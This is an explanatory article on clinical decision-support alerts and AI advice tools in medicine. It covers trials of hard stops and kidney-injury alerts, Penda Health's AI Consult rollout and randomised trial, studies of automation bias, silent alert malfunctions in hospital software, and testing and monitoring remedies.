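The trial ended early, after about six months, because four patients in the near-hard-stop group received treatment late, two the antibiotic and two warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine states that none of the four patients came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people".

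The trial counted a dropped order as a success whether it prevented a bleed or left a patient without a needed drug. At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the stop led them to drop about 85 more. Those 85 dropped orders justify the four known delays only if they prevented enough bleeds, and a trial with 342 alerts was too small to measure that well.

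The university's ethics board at first rejected the study because its members thought the stop would so obviously work that denying it to the control group would be wrong. When the results came out, two of the university's hospitals were using a different check, in which a pharmacist calls any prescriber who orders both drugs. About 300 patients a year still received both, sometimes for good reason, as with certain patients who have HIV. A pharmacist can recognise such exceptions. If a busy prescriber does nothing, the pharmacist still raises the question, whereas under the near-hard stop the patient went without the drug.

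The Philadelphia result is unusual among studies of prescribing alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and that most of those that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit. Another exception was an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery, after which surgical infections rose. Both alerts changed prescribing as their designers intended.

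### Kidney-injury alerts

An alert may do harm even when it doesn't block any action. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reported a randomised trial at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Software can detect acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from a rise in creatinine, a waste product routinely measured in blood, so the alert did not depend on an obscure prediction.

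The trial included 6,030 patients, and clinicians received alerts for about half of them. According to the NHS's summary, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% of those without an alert had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died within 14 days (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Clinicians who received alerts ordered slightly more urine and creatinine tests and recorded kidney injury more often, according to Physician's Weekly. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those without an alert.

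In Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), Wilson said there was no clear cause of the deaths, but asked whether clinicians were giving too much intravenous fluid or becoming distracted. Fluid is a plausible cause because it helps some patients with kidney injury and endangers others, such as those with heart failure. Non-teaching hospitals may also have had fewer specialists available to advise on what to do after the alert. Chance could also explain the result, since seven extra deaths per 100 patients is a very large effect for a message that changed care only slightly, and extreme results are more likely in a subgroup than in a whole trial.

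Later evidence does not confirm the deaths or make a strong case for the alerts. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. They found no reduction in mortality with alerts, though kidney injury was less likely to worsen and patients received more dialysis. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that seven of ten non-randomised studies reported better outcomes for patients, whereas the three earlier randomised trials were less favourable. A hospital that only compares outcomes before and after it switches on an alert may therefore credit the alert with improvements that had other causes.

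### Choosing the moment to interrupt

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health in Kenya changed AI Consult, its language-model tool. Clinicians had to click to use the first version, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Since January 2025, the software has automatically checked the record whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines.

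The result appears in one of three colours. A green tick signals no concern. The clinician can open or ignore a yellow bell. A red pop-up signals a serious problem, and the clinician must view and acknowledge it before continuing. The clinician can still leave the decision unchanged, so even the red pop-up is not a hard stop.

Penda first considered running the check only when the patient was about to go to the laboratory or pharmacy, because there would be fewer interruptions and the clinician's plan would be complete. But in testing, clinicians had often already told the patient the plan by then and were uncomfortable changing it. Some also wrote their notes late, so a patient could be collecting medicines before the software had checked the prescription. Penda had to coach these clinicians to write notes during the visit.

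The software also caused problems when it checked text too early. If a red alert about one field appeared while the clinician was typing in another, acknowledging it triggered a check of the unfinished text, which could produce another red alert. Penda's engineers removed this loop before launch. They also added the green tick, because without it clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. After launch, heavy use slowed the software until its advice came too late, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. These unintended delays took up clinicians' time without making anyone check more carefully.

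### The 2025 rollout

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025, a period covering almost 40,000 visits. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. This let Korom and colleagues compare how often each group finished a visit with a red alert unresolved.

At first, a serious alert went unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits in both groups. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. It then recruited respected colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and told them their rate of unresolved red alerts and how it ranked among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

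Physicians who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. In the first month, treatment errors were 4.3% less common with the tool (95% confidence interval from 3.0% more common to 11.1% less). In the following seven weeks, treatment errors were 12.7% less common (6.8% to 18.3%) and diagnostic errors were 16.0% less common (6.9% to 24.2%). The tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. These figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and about 49% with it.

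Clinicians had to acknowledge pop-ups in both periods, so acknowledgement alone probably had little effect. The coaching may explain much of the improvement, but Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its thresholds, and clinicians had had more time to get used to it.

Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts also penalizes them for rejecting advice, whether or not they are right to reject it. One clinician complained that the tool marked injected drugs red even after a note recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. A clinician in that position can improve their rank by changing a correct prescription. Most red alerts give good advice, so the ranking usually pushes clinicians toward the right decision, but it also discourages them from rejecting the few bad recommendations that human review is supposed to catch.

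The ratings also have weaknesses. The physicians saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490), so part of the improvement may have been in what clinicians recorded rather than what they did. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

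The extra checking raised the median time a clinician spent on a visit from 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 with it. If we treat that difference as an average, Penda's clinicians spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error prevented, though the checking also reduced other kinds of error. That may be worthwhile in a quiet clinic but not in one where patients leave because the queue is too long.

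Korom and colleagues found no clear effect on how patients felt. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients had follow-up data. Patients' later behaviour is a poor guide to the quality of care, since those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, against 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones).

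One infant in the AI group died after the software produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a reassessment of the child's breathing. This happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not reliably appear on screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

### The randomised trial at Penda

Agweyu and colleagues began their trial on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout ended. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned hospital transfer and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

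Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, a raw odds ratio of about 1.08. A possible benefit appears only after adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, which gives an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics with many AI patients, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was.

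Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Their results make such a large benefit unlikely but are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Some clinicians in the control group had probably used the tool during the rollout and learned from it, which would have made the groups more alike. The researchers also added no incentives to follow the advice, unlike in the rollout.

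A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 encounters with red alerts. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. In most encounters clinicians followed only part of the advice, and the panel judged their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6%.

Clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 encounters, so they had followed at least part of it in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions. The pop-up evidently got many clinicians to read the advice and act on it, but in the panel's view they did too little or followed the wrong part.

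Some parts of the advice are much easier to follow than others. Clinicians could copy the software's suggestions into the patient's record in seconds, whereas ordering another test or sending the patient to hospital takes time and may cost the patient money. If clinicians mostly adopted the easy parts, their notes would improve more than their patients' health. The trial's results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Reviewers rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of notes higher in the AI group, but the groups did not differ clearly in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure.

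The 71.6% figure may also be too high. The panel saw the software's advice and worked from the record, which may not have mentioned that a patient refused a test or could not pay for it. But even if the panel was wrong about a third of the cases it criticised, clinicians would have made an unjustified decision in almost half of the encounters.

### Marking the advice that needs checking

Penda uses the colours to rate the clinician's work, while the trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, used them to rate the software's advice. The researchers gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Participants needed at least ten hours of training in language models, according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce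 doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*.

Half of the physicians also saw two warning cues. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to set realistic expectations. The other showed an accuracy score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

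If the cues made no difference on the three sound recommendations, physicians must have gained about 15 points on the three flawed ones. The overall gain is about half the 14-point gap between physicians given sound advice and those given flawed advice in the earlier Pakistani trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. Because the physicians saw both cues together, we can't tell which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely, since general warnings have had little effect in other studies and the light marks which cases to check.

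The cues may work less well on a model's own mistakes than on planted ones. A planted error spoils an otherwise sound recommendation, so other models have a good chance of detecting it. When a case is misleading or the record lacks a key fact, all the models may make the same mistake. The light would then stay green, which could lead a physician to check less than with no light at all.

Suppose physicians catch a share c of errors without lights, a share a when the light warns them, and a share b when it wrongly reassures them. If the light flags a share s of errors, it helps only when

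s·a + (1 − s)·b > c, or equivalently s > (c − b) ÷ (a − b)

If physicians catch 60% of errors without the light, 80% of the errors it flags and 20% of those it misses, the light must flag more than two-thirds of all errors to help. If it flags 90%, physicians catch 74% of all errors. If it flags half, they catch 50%, fewer than without the light. Researchers could estimate these values by repeating the trial with recommendations that a model got wrong without being prompted to.

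### Who should answer first?

Answering before seeing the software's advice should protect clinicians from anchoring on it, but it also makes good advice less influential. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared answering before and after seeing the advice among 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's. One group saw the model's analysis before answering, while the other answered first using conventional references and could revise after seeing the analysis.

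Physicians scored 75% with conventional references, 82% when they saw the model's analysis second, and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (3.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). For the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). They were also about a minute faster per case, though this could be due to chance.

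These results don't show that seeing AI advice first is safer. The researchers planted no errors, and the model scored 87% on its own, so physicians usually gained by deferring to it. An experiment with mostly good advice tends to favour whichever order makes people follow the advice more. Even here, physicians who answered first and then read the model's analysis lowered their score for the diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases and raised it in 36%.

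When physicians answered first, their answers also influenced the model. They pasted them in along with the case, and the model leaned towards them even though it was instructed to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the model answered first. A physician could easily have mistaken this agreement for a second opinion. In principle, the software could avoid this by analysing the case before it receives the physician's answer and showing its analysis afterwards.

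The better order therefore depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose that when physicians see advice first, right advice raises their accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 50, and that committing first reduces these effects to 7 and 30. (All four figures are invented.) If p is the share of advice that is right, committing first is better when

7p − 30(1 − p) > 10p − 50(1 − p)

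which is true when p is below about 87%. With better software, seeing the advice first gives higher average accuracy. A hospital might still prefer to have physicians commit first if the errors this prevents are more serious than the ones it causes.

### Which decisions merit friction?

The same kind of reasoning can help a hospital decide where to put a stop. For a decision that the software flags for checking, let p be the chance that it is wrong and c the chance that friction leads the clinician to correct it when an ordinary alert would not. Let S be the severity of the harm if nobody corrects it, and r the share of that harm that staff could still prevent later. On the other side, let d be the chance that friction delays a correct decision, D the harm of that delay, and t the cost of the clinician's time. Friction is worthwhile when

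p·c·S·(1 − r) > (1 − p)·d·D + t

The table applies this to five decisions, using invented values on an arbitrary scale of harm. For every decision, c is 0.4, and d and t are both 0.1.

| Decision | p | S | r | D | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving ten times the usual dose of a fast-acting infusion | 0.5 | 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 18.0 | 0.35 |
| Accepting advice to cancel a referral for suspected cancer | 0.1 | 80 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
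| Combining warfarin with the antibiotic | 0.5 | 30 | 0.5 | 40 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Giving a first antibiotic for sepsis despite a doubtful allergy | 0.05 | 50 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| Prescribing two strengths of the same tablet | 0.02 | 5 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The overdose order merits a hard stop because it is often a mistake, takes effect before anyone can correct it, and can usually wait a few minutes for a check. The advice against the cancer referral is much less likely to be wrong, but an error would be severe and a short delay would do little harm. Here the physician should have to take an extra step before accepting the advice, such as recording a view before seeing it or getting a colleague to agree. Requiring a written justification for keeping the referral would make the safer choice harder.

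Sepsis is just as dangerous, but there the danger comes from delayed treatment. A hard stop would delay many correct antibiotic orders to prevent a few allergic reactions. A visible warning and a nurse who asks about the allergy while preparing the dose would be safer. The duplicate tablets don't justify an interruption, and removing such alerts would leave clinicians more time for the rest.

The warfarin decision is close. Raising the harm of delay from 40 to 60 makes the check slightly more harmful than helpful, so two careful committees could reach opposite conclusions. A hospital may do better to have the software let the first dose through and require a pharmacist's review before later ones, because bleeding risk from this combination generally builds over days and staff can monitor it with blood tests. This would have spared the patients in Philadelphia most of their wait, but it would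 not work for an infusion that causes harm within minutes.

Explaining a decision to a patient can also make it harder to reverse. At Penda, clinicians found it harder to change a prescription once they had explained it to the patient, even though no one had dispensed the drug yet. A check before that conversation is more likely to change the decision, which raises c without adding any effort. Requiring a typed reason for every alert would probably lower c, because clinicians would learn to type whatever dismissed the alert.

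A hospital can estimate p by running an alert silently and having pharmacists review the orders it would have stopped. The harm of delay is harder to measure because an abandoned order leaves little trace. The Philadelphia researchers found the four delays because they were monitoring patients for unintended effects. A hospital that counted only the dangerous prescriptions its hard stop prevented would record the same four patients as successes.

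## How do decision-support errors go unnoticed?

Decision-support errors can go unnoticed when an alert fails to appear, because clinicians have nothing to review. A decision support system malfunctions when it doesn't work as its designers intended or its users expect. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Two kept an alert from appearing, and each lasted more than two years. The other two set off huge numbers of false alerts, and users complained almost immediately.

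The hospital had built its own outpatient record system, so the researchers could read the source code and question the people who wrote it. They still struggled to work out what had happened.

### A changed drug code

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, often causes an underactive thyroid. The software therefore suggested a thyroid test for any patient who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the alert, which still checked only for code 40.

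One of the researchers discovered the fault in the amiodarone alert by chance in February 2013, after it had gone undetected for 39 months. The researcher was demonstrating the record system for a comparison of products and used the alert as an example, but it failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. Staff corrected the rule the next day.

The fault had no visible effect in its first year. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them. New patients had the new code, but the alert would not have applied to them until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell gradually as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

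As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 patients have taken the drug for at least a year, and that each year a fifth of them stop and the same number of others reach one year on it. The alert would cover all 1,000 patients one year after the code change, 800 after two years and 640 after three. After the first year, coverage would fall by less than 2% a month, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

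### An unfinished edit

After the amiodarone discovery, the researchers plotted how many times each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired each day. The plots showed that the alert reminding clinicians to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, while similar alerts for children aged one, three and four kept firing. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children.

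Staff were supposed to record every rule change by hand in a separate database, but it had no entry for this rule after 2006. The software also kept an automatic log, but a defect in it made it impossible to reconstruct the order or dates of the changes, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes. These showed that somebody had added two conditions to the rule, one about the patient's gender and one about smoking, without specifying which values should match. The software treated the unfinished conditions as false, so no child could trigger the alert.

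Wright and colleagues suspect that an analyst edited this rule by mistake while meaning to change another. Testers would then have checked the intended rule, and nobody routinely retested the others.

Someone later removed the two conditions, also without recording the change. The alert had been working again for more than a year when the researchers discovered that it had once gone 850 days without firing.

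### Two floods of false alerts

A software upgrade introduced the third fault. Programmers had changed the code that processes reminders to prevent conflicts between variables with the same name, and did not expect this to affect any alerts. After the upgrade, reminders appeared for the wrong patients, often several times each. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed many suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. Many users reported the problem immediately, and the hospital fixed it within a few days.

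The fourth fault affected an alert that suggests antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who are not taking one. The alert relied on a separate classification service to recognise these drugs. After the service's server restarted, a database problem caused the service to report that no drug belonged to the antiplatelet classes. The alert then appeared even for patients with coronary artery disease who were already taking aspirin. Users again complained almost at once, but the fault lasted 19 days because the teams involved had trouble finding the cause.

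### Counting alerts that never appeared

To estimate the size of each fault, the researchers calculated how many alerts would have fired without it. They fitted a linear model to the days before and after the fault:

expected firings per day = a + b × date + c × weekend

Here "weekend" is 1 on Saturdays and Sundays and 0 on other days. The term b accounts for the usual growth in alerts over time, and c accounts for the much lower number at weekends. The researchers used the model to predict the number of alerts during the fault and compared the prediction with the actual number.

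| Fault | Expected firings | Actual firings | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amiodarone alert | 33,293 | 23,519 | 9,774 missing |
| Lead alert (850 days) | Not reported | Not reported | 176,708 missing |
| Software upgrade, all alerts | 380,835 | 1,240,017 | 859,182 excess |
| Antiplatelet alert (19 days) | 24,751 | 94,343 | 69,592 excess |

Estimates of how many alerts were missing look more precise than they are. After staff repaired the amiodarone rule, for example, the alert fired for every patient who had missed a test while the rule was broken. If that backlog temporarily raised the number of alerts, including those days in the model would inflate the estimate of missing alerts.

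One child could account for several missing firings, because the lead alert could fire again during a visit whenever another user opened the child's chart or somebody changed it. If each child would have set off the alert ten times (an invented figure), the 176,708 missing firings would represent about 17,700 children. Some of them will have been tested anyway, because a paediatrician can order the test without a reminder and the alert for three-year-olds offered another chance. Wright and colleagues did not measure how many children went untested or whether any came to harm.

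### Why silence lasts longer than noise

Clinicians can easily spot an alert that is obviously wrong, such as a mammogram reminder for a baby boy, but to notice a missing alert they have to remember that it should have appeared. A physician who remembers that patients on amiodarone need thyroid tests can order one without the alert, so the people who depend on the alert most are the least likely to notice when it stops. Staff who joined the hospital after the alert failed may never have known it existed. Clinicians who dismiss dozens of useless alerts a day also have little reason to report that one has stopped appearing.

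At another hospital, an alert that normally fired more than 1,000 times a day stopped firing for four days, and nobody complained. The hospital's software sent imaging orders to an outside service, which judged whether the scan was appropriate, but because of a connection fault the hospital received no results. It learned of the failure only because it had a program that monitored the number of alerts.

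That case comes from *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), which analysed 68 malfunctions at 14 American sites. The researchers collected them through interviews, surveys and searches of alert data. Users reported 37 of the malfunctions, reviews of alert-firing data uncovered 17, and testing found only five.

In 33 of the cases an alert fired when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. In the rest, the alert had the wrong text or action, or slowed the system down. Users notice and report false alerts more readily than missing ones, so false alerts may not be more common. The cases also exclude any malfunction that nobody had found.

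The same limitation applies to the survey that accompanied the Brigham cases. Wright and colleagues sent it to a mailing list for chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical software at hospitals, and received 29 replies. Twenty-seven respondents reported at least one malfunction, and 19 reported malfunctions at least once a year. They said they had found malfunctions through reports from users (24 respondents), their own use of the system (14), ongoing testing (nine) and reviews of performance data (six). No respondent was totally confident that they could prevent or detect every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence that they could.

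The sample was small and not representative, and people who had dealt with malfunctions may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is poor evidence of how common malfunctions are across hospitals. It does show that they happened outside the Brigham too, and the two respondents who reported none may have had malfunctions they didn't detect.

### What goes wrong

The 2018 study classified malfunctions by cause and by how people discovered them. The most common cause, with 14 cases, was a mistake in building a correctly designed rule, such as typing 10 instead of 16 as the minimum age for a chlamydia reminder. In another 11 cases, the design was wrong. One rule was meant to cover all forms of the blood thinner heparin, but the expert who specified it had listed only one.

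New codes caused ten malfunctions, similar to the one caused by the code change for amiodarone. After a new brand of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine came on the market, one medical centre added it to the list of drugs that physicians could order but not to the rule that recommends blood tests. As a result, reminders appeared only for patients on older brands. Defects in the record software caused another ten malfunctions, and seven arose when staff moved rules between computer systems, usually from a test system to the live one. Changes in units or permitted values caused six more. In one case, the software began storing weights in kilograms instead of pounds.

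Just over half of the malfunctions (37) had existed since the rule went live. The other 31 developed later, when something around the rule changed. The two groups require different searches because a sudden change in the number of alerts may reveal a rule that broke, but a rule that never worked has no normal period for comparison.

### Searching a commercial system

The Brigham built its own system, but most American hospitals buy theirs. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for similar faults at Oregon Health & Science University, which uses software from Epic, a large vendor. One of the researchers inspected five years of firing data for 226 alerts and picked out 21 with suspicious patterns. Four were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and the team could not explain the other nine.

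Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four before. Three had reduced or stopped an alert:

- An alert was meant to steer physicians who ordered the blood thinner enoxaparin towards a standard set of orders. It responded to a dummy drug entry, and when pharmacy staff added the real entry to the menu, physicians could order the drug without triggering it.
- A reminder to give patients their flu vaccine before discharge stayed off for two winters. An analyst had to switch it on by hand each season and was on leave both times.
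- An alert about missing height measurements, which staff need to calculate chemotherapy doses, applied to a department that existed in the software mainly for billing and scheduling. When that entry was discontinued, the alert stopped.

Users seem to report alerts that are absurd or suddenly everywhere, but the fourth malfunction suggests that they may put up with one that merely becomes more frequent. After somebody edited an alert about antiplatelet drugs in October 2010, it fired at least twice as often. The edit should have reduced the number of alerts, because it widened the range of drugs that would suppress them. No one could explain the increase or the later decrease.

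Faults are harder to investigate when they are discovered late. When analysts edited a rule in this system, the new version overwrote the old one, so the researchers often had no record of how an alert had worked several years earlier. Kassakian and colleagues think that some of the nine patterns they could not explain were probably malfunctions too.

Four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months (an alert-month is one alert active for one month) is equivalent to about one a year for a hospital with 200 alerts. The true rate is probably higher because of the unexplained cases and because the study included only alerts still in use.

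### Eye drops and nasal sprays

Some faults affect too few patients to be visible in a plot. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which software mishandled the way a patient takes a drug. Varenicline tablets help people stop smoking, but in 2021 American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. One organisation's alert suggested treatment for smokers who were not already receiving any. Its list of treatments automatically included every form of varenicline, so a smoker who used the spray for dry eyes no longer triggered the alert.

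One of the researchers found the fault after he saw a Facebook advertisement for the spray and wondered whether his organisation's drug lists included it. No one had edited the rule, and the alert still fired normally for most smokers.

Several organisations had alerts that recommended beta-blockers, a class of heart drug, for certain cardiac patients. If a patient used timolol, a beta-blocker in eye drops for glaucoma, the software counted the patient as already treated. Cyclosporine eye drops caused the opposite error, an unnecessary alert. Transplant patients who take cyclosporine by mouth or injection need regular blood tests, but one alert also recommended the tests for patients using the eye drops. Staff found the mistake because physicians overrode the alert with comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!"

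Override comments also exposed two of the other false alerts, so hospitals have a reason to read them, even though many are useless, as in Riyadh. But clinicians can't comment on an alert they never see, so comments can't expose cases like the nasal spray. Wright and colleagues recommend searching drug lists for any that contain both a form that acts on the whole body and one that acts locally, because such lists are often wrong. They also recommend notifying analysts automatically when an existing drug becomes available in a new form.

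### Missing fentanyl in Chattanooga

Software that uses newer methods can mislead people in the same way when it gives no warning. *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*, a KFF Health News report published by CBS News and, in June, by HealthDay (2026), describes a case at Erlanger Baroness, a large hospital in Chattanooga. The hospital used Sentri7, which incorporates AI and looks for signs that staff are stealing drugs. Sentri7 monitors staff and doesn't advise on treatment, so it is not clinical decision support. But people who rely on it can make the same omission error by assuming that no alert means nothing is wrong.

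Drug diversion monitoring software compares records from electronic drug cabinets with patients' records. If a nurse takes out more fentanyl than the records show was given to the patient or discarded, the software should flag the difference for a person to investigate.

The public account of the software's failure comes from a Tennessee Board of Nursing disciplinary order, which the nurse signed to settle the case against him. According to the order, he admitted taking fentanyl left over from operations between March and June 2025, at first once or twice a week and eventually every day. Colleagues raised concerns around 30 June, after seeing him slur his words and sway with his eyes closed. The hospital then audited his records and found about five instances of missing drugs that the software had not flagged, as well as other inconsistencies that it "should have" flagged.

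The order does not establish why the software missed them, but it describes the product as being in an "initial learning phase" at the hospital. An executive at Wolters Kluwer, which sells the software, told reporters that there is no such phase, because the company trains the software on nine to 12 months of a new hospital's past data. She was speaking generally, and the company declined to answer questions about Erlanger. The founder of a consulting firm suggested that the hospital might have used the product incorrectly. A drug security pharmacist at Johns Hopkins said that in his experience such software works less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently. The hospital declined to comment.

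The number of unflagged instances is also hard to interpret. Someone who steals weekly and then daily over four months must steal far more than five times. The software may have flagged some of the other thefts, or they may have left no trace in the records. If a nurse records leftover fentanyl as discarded but keeps it, the amounts will match and comparing the records won't reveal the theft.

An earlier study had made the product look very reliable. According to CBS News, researchers ran it on two years of data from ten hospitals, and it found all 22 nurses already known to have stolen drugs, from a week to a year and a half sooner than people had. The study's lead author worked for the company that then owned the product. Because the test covered only nurses who had already been caught, it could not show how many other thieves the software would miss. Erlanger also had no duty to report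 the failure publicly.

### Testing rules on fictional patients

Hospitals can use regression tests to check whether a change has broken an alert that used to work, without waiting for complaints. For each rule, analysts create fictional patients who should trigger the alert and others who just miss its criteria, such as a child slightly below the minimum age, and record the expected result for each. After an upgrade or an edit, they rerun every rule on its test patients, including rules that nobody meant to change, and investigate any result that differs from the expected one.

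Such a test would have caught the unfinished lead rule as soon as a fictional two-year-old failed to trigger it. It would probably also have caught the faulty upgrade, if the testers checked for alerts that should not appear. The amiodarone fault would have been harder to catch, because a test patient whose record dated from before November 2009 would still have had the old code, and the alert would have worked. The testers would have needed to enter a new amiodarone prescription with a start date more than a year in the past. Tests therefore have to create new orders the way clinicians currently do.

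The antiplatelet fault began when a server restarted, although nobody had changed the rule. A regression test run after each edit would have missed it, but an automatic daily test would have caught it.

A rule can work in the test system but fail in the live one because somebody forgot to copy the list of drugs it uses. Wright and colleagues found that some organisations forbid testing in the live system, and that several have to rebuild their rules by hand in each system. Kassakian and colleagues doubt that hospitals can retest every rule after every change, because departments, codes and drug lists change so often. Automation would reduce the work, though somebody would still have to write and update the tests. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* examines whether developers can automate the tests with open-source software.

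### Recording changes

A reliable change log automatically records who edited a rule, when, and what it looked like before. Staff can spot an accidental edit, like the one to the lead rule, by comparing the log with the changes they had planned. The Brigham's database of rule changes could not reveal such edits because staff had to enter each change themselves, and an analyst who edits the wrong rule by mistake will not record the edit.

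A log of rule changes would not have helped with the amiodarone alert, which failed because a code changed and nobody updated the rule that used it. The hospital would have needed a tool that lists every rule using a code before anyone changes that code. A log of software and server changes could have helped staff trace the other two faults once users complained, but it would not have revealed that the alerts were wrong.

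### Monitoring how often alerts fire

Software can also watch for unusual numbers of alerts. Kassakian and colleagues tried control charts, a method from industrial quality control. If an alert fires an average of m times a month, and the number varies only by chance, nearly all months should fall between

m − 3√m and m + 3√m

For an alert that averages 100 firings a month, the chart's limits are 70 and 130. If the alert stops firing, the chart flags the first month with no firings. But for an alert that averages four, the lower limit is −2, so a month with no firings does not cross it. This test can detect that an alert has stopped only if it averages more than nine firings a month. Another test flags eight points in a row on the same side of the average, which works for rarer alerts but takes eight months if each point is a month.

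In Oregon, 154 of the 226 alerts had a steady enough history for control charts. Among these, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 patterns that had looked suspicious to the researcher, a sensitivity of 95%. They also flagged 44 others, for a positive predictive value of 29%. These figures measure agreement with one expert's judgment, and most of the patterns the expert picked out did not prove to be malfunctions. Only three of the 62 flagged alerts had a confirmed malfunction, though some of the unexplained ones may have had one too. Analysts could come to ignore a monitor that gives mostly false alarms, as clinicians ignore drug alerts.

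Wright and colleagues list monitoring as a remedy for all four Brigham faults. It would have caught three of them within days, but users reported two of those anyway because they produced a surge of alerts, so the main benefit would have been catching the failure of the lead-screening alert. The number of amiodarone alerts didn't change in the first year and then fell so slowly that a monitor comparing each month with the last few might never have flagged the decline.

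Monitoring the data that a rule uses would have worked much better. New prescriptions under code 40 must have stopped when the code changed, even though the alerts continued. An analyst found the carbamazepine fault this way, after noticing a sudden drop in prescriptions for one of the older brands.

The table shows which methods would probably have caught each of the four faults.

| Fault | Regression tests | Log of rule changes | Monitoring of firings | Monitoring of the rule's data |
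|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amiodarone | Yes, with a newly entered prescription | No | Slowly, and not in the first year | Yes |
| Lead | Yes, if staff retest all rules | Yes, if staff review it | Yes | No |
| Software upgrade | Yes, if testers look for unwanted alerts | No | Yes | No |
| Antiplatelet drugs | Only if they run on a schedule | No | Yes | Yes, if it covers the outside service |

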